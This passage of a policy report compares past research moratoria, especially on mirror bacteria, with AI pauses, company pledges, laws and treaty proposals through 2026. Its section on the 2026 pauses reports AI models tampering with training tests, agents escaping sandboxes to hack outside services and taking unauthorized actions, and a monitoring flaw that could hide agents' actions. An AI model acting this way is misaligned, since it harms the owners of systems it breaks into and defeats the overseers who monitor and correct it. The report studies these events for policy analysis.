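| The field agreed that the harm would be uncontainable | The 2024 authors rejected both physical containment and weakened organisms | Ellington doubts that the bacteria would thrive |
| No company had invested in the dangerous capability | No known company depends on mirror bacteria | Drug companies want mirror molecules, which the bacteria might make cheaply |
| The community was small | The authors included leading researchers from several countries | Other fields could unintentionally develop the missing parts |
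| No state was racing | No government has announced a programme to get there first | The US, China and the EU all funded early research |
| The pioneers were willing to stop | Adamala and Church signed the warning | Some laboratories have stated the goal of making a mirror cell |

Commercial incentives could change. Inventors once patented left-handed glucose as a calorie-free sweetener, but it never reached the market because it cost too much to make. If companies want large amounts of mirror molecules and chemical methods remain expensive, some may become interested in organisms that could make them. *Mirror life at the crossroads* reports that a speaker at a Biophysical Society of Japan symposium presented estimates of the economic value of mirror-life applications, although the symposium also covered risks and regulation.

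Governments also cannot rule out that some state will enter a race to create mirror bacteria. Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarizes a RAND report that recommends the United States cooperate with China and warns that an agreement only among allies could provoke the competition it was meant to prevent. A mirror bacterium would make a poor weapon if it also killed the attacker's people and crops, but some governments might wrongly believe they could control it.

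A single case cannot show that all five conditions were necessary. The recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974 and the H5N1 pause of 2012 also held, although many of the scientists involved expected containment to work. Those pauses were meant to be short, so believing that the harm cannot be contained may matter more when scientists give up a line of research indefinitely.

Another, simpler explanation is that nobody knows how to make a mirror bacterium. Most experts think it will take one to three decades, according to GESDA. Cuéllar and colleagues estimate that $500 million to $1 billion might shorten that time. A scientist who stops now therefore gives up a distant goal and perhaps some grants, but doesn't lose an imminent discovery to a rival. The 14-day limit on embryo research was similarly easy to keep until 2016, when scientists first grew embryos for almost that long.

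The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the scientists who issued the warning do not believe anyone is now trying to create mirror bacteria. Outsiders could easily miss the early stages of such a project, which would look much like permitted work on mirror molecules. The restraint is good evidence that scientists can abandon a goal they once valued, but almost no evidence of what they would do if success were close.

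Acting early still has an advantage because few people yet have money or careers that depend on mirror bacteria. But there may be less time than expected. In 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota reported a synthetic cell of ordinary handedness that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. In January of that year, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, argued that sufficiently powerful AI could make mirror bacteria possible much sooner. The first test of the restraint will probably be the mirror ribosome rather than a whole bacterium, because the ribosome would be useful by itself and at least one laboratory is already trying to build it.

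## AI research: the pledges, pauses and laws so far

Restraint in AI began with publication, as it had in nuclear physics. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue a passage of text in fairly convincing prose, but released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent graduates of Brown University had published a copy of similar size. The delay gave people about nine months to study possible misuse, but it did not slow the research, and OpenAI announced the much larger GPT-3 the next year.

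In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival, tried to repeat the 1975 conference on recombinant DNA by bringing AI researchers and executives to Asilomar. They adopted 23 principles, each with the support of at least 90 percent of participants. Under one principle, developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Under another, AI systems that improve themselves should be subject to "strict safety and control measures." Unlike the biologists' rules of 1975, the AI principles named no experiments to postpone, and no single funder could enforce them, because companies were paying for much of the work.

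In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the same institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. The letter argued that society had paused other dangerous technologies, such as human cloning, heritable editing and gain-of-function research. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly.

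No major laboratory agreed to the pause, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause. The criticism was fair, because OpenAI had not published how much computing power it used to train GPT-4, so outsiders could not tell which systems would be more powerful than GPT-4. Altman also said that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5. OpenAI may therefore have kept to part of the requested pause by coincidence, which shows that a laboratory's inactivity is weak evidence of deliberate restraint.

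### Company promises to stop

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety levels modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for germs. The policy matched dangerous capabilities with the safeguards a model would need. Anthropic promised a moratorium on training if its models became too capable for its existing safeguards, to last until it had better ones.

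Other companies made similar promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them pledged not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below certain limits. But each company set its own limits and judged whether its own models had reached them. In 2025 OpenAI gave itself permission to adjust its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

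Anthropic dropped the general promise to pause in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It would still delay development if it had a significant lead over its competitors and could not make a strong case that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, but only until it lost that lead. The new policy also required regular public reports on risk and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

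Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Some supporters also thought the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. The argument about competitors is reasonable, since a company that waits alone may lose its influence without making anyone safer. But every company in a close race can make the same argument, and the companies most likely to meet the new condition are those far enough ahead to lose little by waiting.

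Anthropic is not known to have stopped a training run because of its original promise. After weakening that promise, the company paused some of its work several times within a year. Its decisions to stop evidently did not depend mainly on a written promise.

### The pauses of 2026

Most of these pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and the company's software rewards success. A model may learn to cheat, for example by tampering with the test that grades it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of such training on the model Claude Mythos Preview in February after noticing signs of cheating. By April, staff were producing training tasks faster than they could check them. Anthropic froze all changes to these tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent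 of them.

Events in July drew public attention. During an internal test, OpenAI's agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped their restricted environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. On 30 July Anthropic reported that its models had broken into real computer systems during three tests by outside contractors, who had mistakenly left the internet connected. A few days later the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that another Anthropic model had taken unauthorized actions during one of its tests.

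Both companies then stopped some work. OpenAI had a further reason, because early tests suggested that its next model, Astra, might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this may have been the first time a leading laboratory publicly slowed work on a model because of cyber risks.

| Company and date | Trigger | What stopped | How long | Who checked |
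|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Faulty training tasks that rewarded cheating | Changes to reinforcement learning tasks | About a month | Its own staff |
| OpenAI, July–August | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's possible cyber abilities | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release; its largest planned run | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | Its own staff, while outside evaluators studied the attack and the monitoring system |
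| Anthropic, August | Unauthorized actions during cyber tests | Outside cyber tests of unreleased models; higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks for most of the training | Its own staff, with an outside review of the incidents planned |
| OpenAI, September | A research model got limited access to the internet | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Its own staff, using AI agents to test the defences |
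| Anthropic, November | No incident, according to the company | The start of training for its next model; general release of new frontier models | At least six weeks for the training | Its own staff; outside evaluators had begun working inside the company |

None of these pauses stopped all of a company's research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that smaller training runs and tests continued in August while the largest run was on hold. The company added monitoring that used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored. If staff could not dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes, they were expected to stop the activity.

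Before OpenAI released Astra, it ran a test based on the Hugging Face attack. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 percent of trials, while Astra never did. The company restarted its large run on 28 August but had to pause again 23 days later because a research model had used a configuration error to reach the internet. The September incident shows that OpenAI had resumed before its containment was secure enough, but it doesn't show that the Astra test was wrong, since a different model or fault may have been involved.

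During the September pause, OpenAI told teams of agents to try to escape their restricted environments. The agents found software flaws that let them get out and reach the live internet, according to a company statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, but announced this only on 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. It had been more open in August, when it said early in the month that it was pausing parts of its work on Astra. Its largest run was still on hold when it gave the details on 18 August.

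Outside evaluators had more access than the public. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI safety, each sent one person to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they used OpenAI's devices and were accompanied by company staff. The evaluators found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring system. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a summary, which the company could redact.

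According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood had not verified OpenAI's fixes when they published their summary. Their review also examined how well the company monitored its agents, not whether it had stopped the training it said it had stopped. The review was useful because it found a flaw the company had missed, but it was not yet the kind of verification that would let a rival feel safe pausing too.

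Even the companies may not know when it is safe to continue. Anthropic later admitted that its pre-release checks had not revealed how badly its models could misbehave. A pause that ends when a model is judged safe therefore depends partly on tests that have already missed something important.

### The letter, the essay and the accord

In early June Anthropic called for the leading laboratories to slow down together, because AI might soon build its own successors faster than society could manage the risks. It did not offer to pause alone. The Next Web points out that the company released a powerful new model, Claude Fable 5, within days.

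The July incidents gave the idea much wider support. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that they asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier AI development if necessary. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the letter, and their companies endorsed it within hours.

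The employees asked for a way to postpone experiments later but, unlike the scientists who signed the Berg letter in 1974, did not promise to postpone any particular experiment. The attacks are enough to explain the August pauses, since OpenAI began stopping work immediately after the Hugging Face attack, though some people in the industry credited the employees. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

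Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, defined pacing more loosely in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). She said it meant giving laboratories enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than imposing a fixed delay. This suits engineering, because nobody knows in advance how long a repair will take. But it makes a pause harder to check, since someone has to decide which standards are reasonable and whether the company has met them.

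On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". As Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, summarizes it, the plan had three steps:

1. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with access similar to an employee's.
2. Industry and democratic governments would jointly control the pace of AI.
3. The United States would seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

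Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Altman agreed with the general argument and promised OpenAI would match the commitment, and Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and cited his company's decision to delay one of its models. The rivals found it much easier to agree on letting evaluators in than on slowing down. A company that lets evaluators in gives up some secrecy, but it can still train its models.

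On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It called for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord was voluntary and legally unenforceable. The same day Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. He had already said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". The US government therefore endorsed closer inspection of AI companies but rejected the slowdown that Amodei thought should follow.

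### A waiting period for self-improving AI

Companies increasingly use AI to develop new AI. OpenAI claimed that, by mid-August, its research organization was using 3.1 days of AI agents' work for every day of human labour (Fortune, 2026). If a model eventually designed and trained a better successor without human help, and the successor did the same, progress could become very fast. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement.

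In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei called a full version of this process dangerous for any company to attempt. He wanted Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build a more capable one. Anthropic had adopted a 14-day wait for itself. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay, notes that the company's rule exempts safety research.

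A fixed wait limits how many generations of AI can follow one another in a year. Even if all the other work took no time, a 14-day wait would allow at most about 26 generations, a 60-day wait about six, and a 90-day wait about four. The wait does not limit how much better each generation can be, so a company could still make a large advance in a single step.

An inspector who could see when training ended could easily check the number of days. The exemption for safety research would be harder to check, because an engineer who uses a new model to find out why training fails may be making the next system safer, more capable, or both. The biological weapons treaty's exemption for protective work is hard to check for the same reason.

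Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the first stage of training its next model, from November to January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that more than 100 staff moved to safety work. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay went beyond what the company's weakened policy clearly required. It does not seem to have hurt the company much financially at first. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*, cites a CNBC report that Anthropic's shares rose about 9 percent that day. One day's trading is weak evidence, especially for a company that had gone public less than two weeks earlier.

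Anthropic's delay did not bind Google or OpenAI, and both kept releasing models. Google had launched four versions of Gemini 4 since mid-October, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* that Pachocki suggested companies use perplexity to compare their progress and coordinate a slowdown. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives each correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as though it were choosing among eight equally likely words. A better model has lower perplexity. OpenAI published how its own figures had improved and asked other companies to do the same.

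Companies could use a measure based on perplexity to agree on how fast their models should improve. But the result depends on the test text and how their software divides it into pieces. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity. The measure would therefore be most useful for comparing pretraining, and companies would need another way to track reinforcement learning, the stage that caused most of the trouble in 2026.

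Some critics wanted much stronger limits. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who had proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw AI "too powerful for humans to control". Amodei opposed even a pause. He thought stopping was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian governments might build powerful AI first.

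Others feared that the limits would protect the largest companies. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argued that established laboratories could afford the lawyers and would help write the rules. He also worried about officials with the power to shut AI down. Exempting small companies would address part of this objection but would leave open how to supervise the officials.

### What Washington and Beijing say about each other

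American officials often cite China's progress as a reason not to slow down. When asked about a pause in May 2025, Vice President JD Vance worried that China might keep going and leave Americans dependent on its AI. The next month David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said China was perhaps three to six months behind. A small lead makes a pause look risky, even to people who accept that the technology is dangerous.

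Chinese officials more often complain about how the competition is organized. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned against disorderly competition between countries. That July, Premier Li Qiang said AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and he proposed an international organization for cooperation. These statements supported international rules but did not commit Chinese laboratories to slow down.

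American companies' calls for restraint also meet suspicion in China. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares only days before its June appeal. The article gives an academic's view, not the Chinese government's. But the timing gave people reason to suspect a commercial motive, and they had no way to check whether that was the reason for the appeal.

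After Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, their governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold talks on AI. The United States called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The reporting channel may help during an accident, but it does not limit AI training in either country.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that a slowdown in the United States would also slow China, contrary to the common fear that China would keep moving at the same speed. It estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work closely. Chinese laboratories learn from American models' answers, published ideas and proven methods, among other things, so they would have less to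 copy if American companies moved more slowly.

ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American computing power or automated research would shrink America's lead over China but probably not eliminate it. The estimate of how much China gains by following American work is uncertain, and Chinese laboratories might put more effort into original research if they had less to copy. Still, the argument weakens the assumption that China catches up by a month for every month the United States delays.

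### Which laws reach research

Most AI laws apply when a company releases or uses a system. That leaves a gap, because the attacks of July 2026 happened during testing, and a company can use a powerful model to speed up its own research without selling it.

The European Union's AI Act has two exemptions for research. It does not apply to AI developed and used solely for scientific research. It also does not generally apply to research, testing or development before a model or system goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. A university or company can therefore experiment without first meeting all the requirements for a product.

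For the largest models, the exemption is narrower than it sounds. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount, or of learning that it will. Once the model is on the market, the developer must also assess risks from its development and protect it from theft, so a company that plans to sell a model in Europe has reason to consider these duties while training it. A model that the company uses only internally may stay outside the Act if it is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights.

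| Jurisdiction | Training or internal use | Release or use by others |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Notification of very large training runs; risk duties that look back at development once a model is on the market | Testing, documentation, incident reports and risk reduction for the largest models |
| California, since January 2026 | Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use and send the state regular summaries | A public report when a new frontier model is released |
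| New York, from January 2027 | Published safety plans and incident reports, broadly following California's approach | Disclosure about frontier models |
| Illinois, under its laws on hiring and therapy | No limits on training | Limits on discriminatory AI in employment and on AI acting as a therapist |

California's law, SB 53, comes closest to addressing automated research because it covers models that a company uses only inside its own laboratory. However, it relies on disclosure and does not let an official stop a training run. New York's RAISE Act would originally have forbidden the release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version also relies mainly on disclosure.

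Both states reserve their main duties for companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to Lawfare. This spares small firms, although some start-ups say they still face extra costs. It also leaves a gap for research, because a laboratory with rich investors and no product could train a very powerful model and still have too little revenue for those main duties to apply.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI also exclude research that a company does not offer to the public. In the United States, the largest gap in regulation is at the federal level. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, a rule that covered research before release. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and that December he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

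OpenAI now says that companies should have to report publicly on their progress towards self-improving AI. Amodei wants a federal law to go further, with mandatory risk assessments before training, independent tests of models and government power to block unsafe ones. He would let states keep stricter rules, according to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. In early December 2026 these were still proposals. The new Congress was due to meet in January, when Anthropic also planned to start training its next model.

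## What the cases share and which lessons carry over to AI research

The eight restraints outside AI took different forms and met different ends.

| Case | Form of restraint | Who was bound | How compliance was checked | What loosened or broke it | What rivals abroad did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | Publication restraint, then a secrecy law | Authors and editors who agreed; after 1946, everyone in the United States | A committee read papers before publication; later, security officials | French publication ended the 1939 plan; government control replaced the 1940 one | The French published in 1939; wartime rivals then fell silent; the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 |
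| Biological weapons | Treaty ban | Member states | No inspections; members could complain to the Security Council | A secret Soviet programme | The Soviet Union expanded its work after signing |
| Recombinant DNA | Voluntary moratorium, then a funding condition | Scientists who agreed; then those with NIH money | University committees and NIH reviewers | Safety evidence, European competition, commercial interest | Western Europe adopted similar rules, then pressed for looser ones |
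| Cryptography | Voluntary prior review and export licences | Authors who chose to submit papers; exporters | The NSA read papers; officials reviewed products | Foreign software, commercial pressure, faster computers, lawsuits | Foreign companies sold strong encryption; some allies loosened their rules |
| 14-day embryo limit | Statute or guidelines | Everyone in some countries; elsewhere, those who accept the guidelines | Licences and inspections in Britain; scientific review elsewhere | The main stem-cell society dropped its prohibition in 2021; British and Dutch law kept the limit | Many countries chose 14 days; some were stricter |
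| Heritable editing | Statutes, guidelines and a US spending clause | Depends on the country | Ethics boards and regulators | He Jiankui broke the rules in 2018 | Most countries with a policy prohibit it, with very different penalties |
| Gain-of-function research | Voluntary pause, then funding conditions | Signatories; then those with US federal money | Colleagues, universities and funding agencies | New rules ended the pauses; later governments tightened them again | Leading foreign groups joined the 2012 pause; US funding rules do not reach laboratories without US money |
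| Mirror bacteria | Voluntary commitments and a US funding ban | Scientists and funders who agreed; those with US federal money | Little beyond the review of grants | Nothing so far | No government has announced a programme |

People usually kept to these restraints as long as they gave up little by doing so. Whether a rule held when someone badly wanted to break it therefore shows more about its strength than a long period of compliance does.

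### Why restraints loosened

Recombinant DNA is the only case in which researchers used experiments to answer much of the question behind the restraint. Heritable editing and mirror bacteria have no equivalent of the mouse tests, because the restraints forbid the decisive experiments.

Competition also led governments to relax restraints without waiting for evidence that doing so was safe. Under European pressure, NIH loosened its rules on viral DNA before all the safety tests were complete. The cryptography controls ended largely for commercial reasons, although no one had shown that strong encryption was harmless to intelligence agencies.

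Companies sometimes support restraints on research. Companies that edit patients' ordinary cells have supported limits on embryo editing, which they had no plans to sell. AI companies, by contrast, would have to stop improving their models, which are their main products.

Some organizations loosened their rules when the rules began to constrain them. The stem-cell society dropped its 14-day prohibition within five years of the first experiments to come near the limit. Anthropic weakened its promise to pause when its models had become far more capable than when it made the promise. Both had other reasons, but the timing suggests that a promise about a distant danger is a poor predictor of what people will do when the danger is close.

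Restraints can also tighten, as they did for gain-of-function research. The US government stopped funding some experiments in 2014 after laboratory accidents, and did so again in 2025 after years of argument over the origin of COVID-19. Neither the accidents nor the argument established how dangerous the experiments were, so a frightening event can evidently change policy more than a risk estimate can.

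Vermeer concluded in 2024 that a moratorium on AI research was unlikely to succeed without agreement on the risks, but thought a serious incident might change this. After the attacks of July 2026, companies paused some work, but each decided separately and soon resumed. Vermeer also thought a successful pause might need trusted organizations to turn agreement into rules. The National Academy of Sciences and NIH did this for recombinant DNA, but AI has no equally trusted body whose rules the leading companies must follow.

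### When rivals held back too

Competition undermined restraint most when rivals could take the credit or sales that others gave up, as French physicists could in 1939 and foreign software companies could in the 1990s. Rivals held back together most easily when each had its own reason to do so. European physicists, for example, stopped publishing on fission because their countries were at war, not because Szilard had persuaded them.

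Rivals can also loosen their rules together. In the 1970s, biologists on each side of the Atlantic cited the other side's rules to argue for weaker ones at home. OpenAI's 2025 policy could lead to the same result, because it lets the company loosen its own rules in response to a less careful rival.

Scholars of nuclear history have studied cooperation between hostile governments more closely. In a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field, Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues contrast the failed American plan of 1946 with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The plan would have preserved an American advantage. By the time of the treaty, each superpower could destroy the other, and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that a similar agreement on AI is likely until the major powers agree on what a stable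 balance would be and see benefits in mutual restraint.

Only a few countries lead in AI, which should make agreement easier, but a pause by the United States and China alone would not be enough. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Catching up may take longer than these estimates, because developers who learn from the leaders would have less to copy once the leaders paused. Even so, a pause meant to last for decades would have to cover countries that are not yet serious competitors.

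A close race may also make safety work less helpful than it appears. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which investing in safety can increase the overall danger, because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. This result comes from a model rather than from observing AI companies, but it is a reason to ask whether companies that announce better safeguards are also speeding up.

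### Counting chips and copying models

President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. By Vermeer's count, only ten have ever acquired them, although dozens could have. One of the ten, South Africa, dismantled its weapons. He notes that efforts to stop the spread focused on physical things that governments could monitor, such as fissile material, weapons tests and missiles. Knowledge was much harder to contain, because a country that failed to steal a secret could often rediscover it.

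Chips are the most obvious equivalent in AI. Scher and colleagues point out that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors in them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine needed to produce those processors. China is building its own supply chain, but new factories are expensive and hard to hide. Inspectors could therefore follow new chips from the factory to the data centre.

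The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material does not go into weapons, already does something comparable. It uses more than 1,400 cameras, 400 other sensors and 23,000 seals. Under a 1987 treaty, American and Soviet inspectors also monitored each other's former missile factories, and could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles leaving them. This shows that governments can agree to inspections even when they deeply distrust each other.

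But chips are harder to find than uranium. They are not radioactive, and smugglers may already have hidden some. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that governments may also stockpile chips before an agreement or refuse to show inspectors their military data centres. Most AI computing power is still in relatively few large facilities, which makes inspection easier. However, the danger depends on the absolute number of hidden chips, so a country could account for 95 percent of its chips and still have enough left for a forbidden project.

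A trained model is even harder to control. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone who has them can run the model. Barnett reports that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the best openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Training also leaves many copies on different machines, and nobody has found a way to prove to a rival that every copy is gone.

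Someone who steals a bomb design still needs plutonium, but stealing a model's weights lets the thief skip training, the most expensive step. In this respect, models resemble encryption software, which kept spreading after officials tried to stop its export. Counting chips could help prevent the training of a dangerous model but would do much less once the model had leaked.

In his report, Vermeer reaches a similar conclusion through different reasoning. He thinks nuclear rules could be a useful guide if dangerous AI remains expensive to build and depends on equipment that governments can track. If dangerous AI becomes cheap, he prefers the approach taken with genetic engineering, in which trusted scientific bodies helped researchers agree on rules, and he warns against repeating the encryption controls. The same model could fit the first case while a company is training it and the second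 after someone has copied it.

Barnett distinguishes losses that governments could reverse from those they could not. A country that refuses inspections can later accept them, and a legislature that gives in to lobbyists can later pass a law. Widespread distribution of chips would be difficult to undo. Barnett considers it almost impossible to reverse the publication of a better algorithm or the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model.

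### A treaty that would restrict research

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every mental task. Their draft treaty would let people keep using existing AI but limit the training of new models.

| Arithmetic operations used in training | Treatment under the draft |
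|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ | Forbidden |

The upper limit is a tenth of the amount of computing at which the European Union presumes a model poses systemic risk. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times as much computing as the draft would allow. To prevent secret training, the draft would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility.

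These limits would weaken as algorithms improved. If the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of *r* each year, it falls a hundredfold in log 100 ÷ log *r* years. Barnett cites estimates of *r* from 3 to 60. At 3, training that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need only 10²² in about 4.2 years, and so escape monitoring. At 60, this would take about 13 months. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

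For this reason, the draft would also restrict research on:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways to train a model on scattered chips outside monitored facilities
- better methods of manufacturing AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

An international body would decide which of this work to monitor and which to forbid. Governments could not fund, teach, publish or host forbidden research. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Whistleblowers would be protected and could be offered asylum.

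The draft would allow research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, as long as it did not advance general abilities. This exception is hard to apply. A better way to train a medical model with little data might work just as well for a general one, and an inspector could not tell from the experiment which use the researcher had in mind. The biological weapons treaty has the same weakness. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers could pursue some new approaches without attracting attention.

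Another problem is that inspections of suspicious sites would need the consensus of an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China. As written, the rule seems to let either country block an inspection of its own sites, much as a permanent member of the Security Council can block an investigation of biological weapons. Continuous monitoring of declared data centres would make this less serious, but surprise inspections matter most at hidden sites.

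Scher and colleagues cite Asilomar, atomic secrecy and export controls on cryptography as precedents for restricting research, but all three are weaker precedents than they first appear. The Asilomar scientists forbade only a few experiments, the courts never settled whether atomic secrecy covers a private citizen's own ideas, and the export controls failed to stop knowledge of cryptography from spreading.

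A more encouraging precedent in their report is the International Science and Technology Center, which governments set up in 1994 to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work. It gave the scientists a reason not to look for weapons work elsewhere, so it did not have to find and punish rule-breakers. A similar programme could help enforce a limit on AI research, though competing with AI companies' salaries would probably be expensive.

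### People, money and time

Voluntary restraint was easiest in small fields, such as recombinant DNA research in 1974 and cryptography around 1980. Estimates by Scher and colleagues show that how AI research compares in size depends on whom a rule would cover.

| Group | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| People critical to frontier AI development | Hundreds |
| Technical staff at leading AI companies | 5,000 |
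| People who attend top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions, perhaps tens of millions |

The figure for leading companies starts from the 2,708 contributors named in six developers' reports on their models and adds an allowance for companies that do not publish such lists. A limit on very large training runs could focus on these companies, but a ban on publishing better algorithms would have to cover many more people, including academics who have never trained a frontier model.

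The count of human researchers will matter less as AI does more of the work. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to substantially speed up the creation of superintelligence, so treaty inspectors could let people run them freely. If OpenAI's later claims about how much research its AI agents do are right, inspectors would have to monitor how companies use existing models as well as how they train new ones. Barnett expects that to be much harder.

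The clearest difference between AI and recombinant DNA research is financial. No funder has as much power over AI companies as NIH had over university biologists, so governments would need to use licences, chip sales or market access instead. The companies also have far more to lose than most biologists had. Barnett expects them to lobby against restraint, and thinks their influence will grow as more businesses and armies depend on their products.

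Vermeer draws a warning from the cryptography controls, which set the government against an industry that the economy increasingly needed. He thinks officials should count economic strength as part of national security when they design AI rules. The advice is sensible, but it leaves open what to do if the most profitable model is also the most dangerous one.

Fixed limits are harder to maintain in AI research because the field moves so quickly. Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research was more than 25 years old before any laboratory could test it, whereas the 56-bit limit on exported encryption became obsolete in a few years. Customers demanded looser encryption rules as the permitted products became less useful. A limit on AI training would instead need to become stricter, because the permitted training would produce more dangerous models over time. A regulator would have to keep banning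 things that people had been allowed to do.

Vermeer describes a related problem that the technology scholar David Collingridge identified in 1980. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people depend on the technology and it is hard to change. Mirror bacteria are still at the early stage, which is one reason scientists could give them up. Companies have been making money from AI for years, and researchers still disagree about its worst dangers.

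### Whether experiments could justify looser rules

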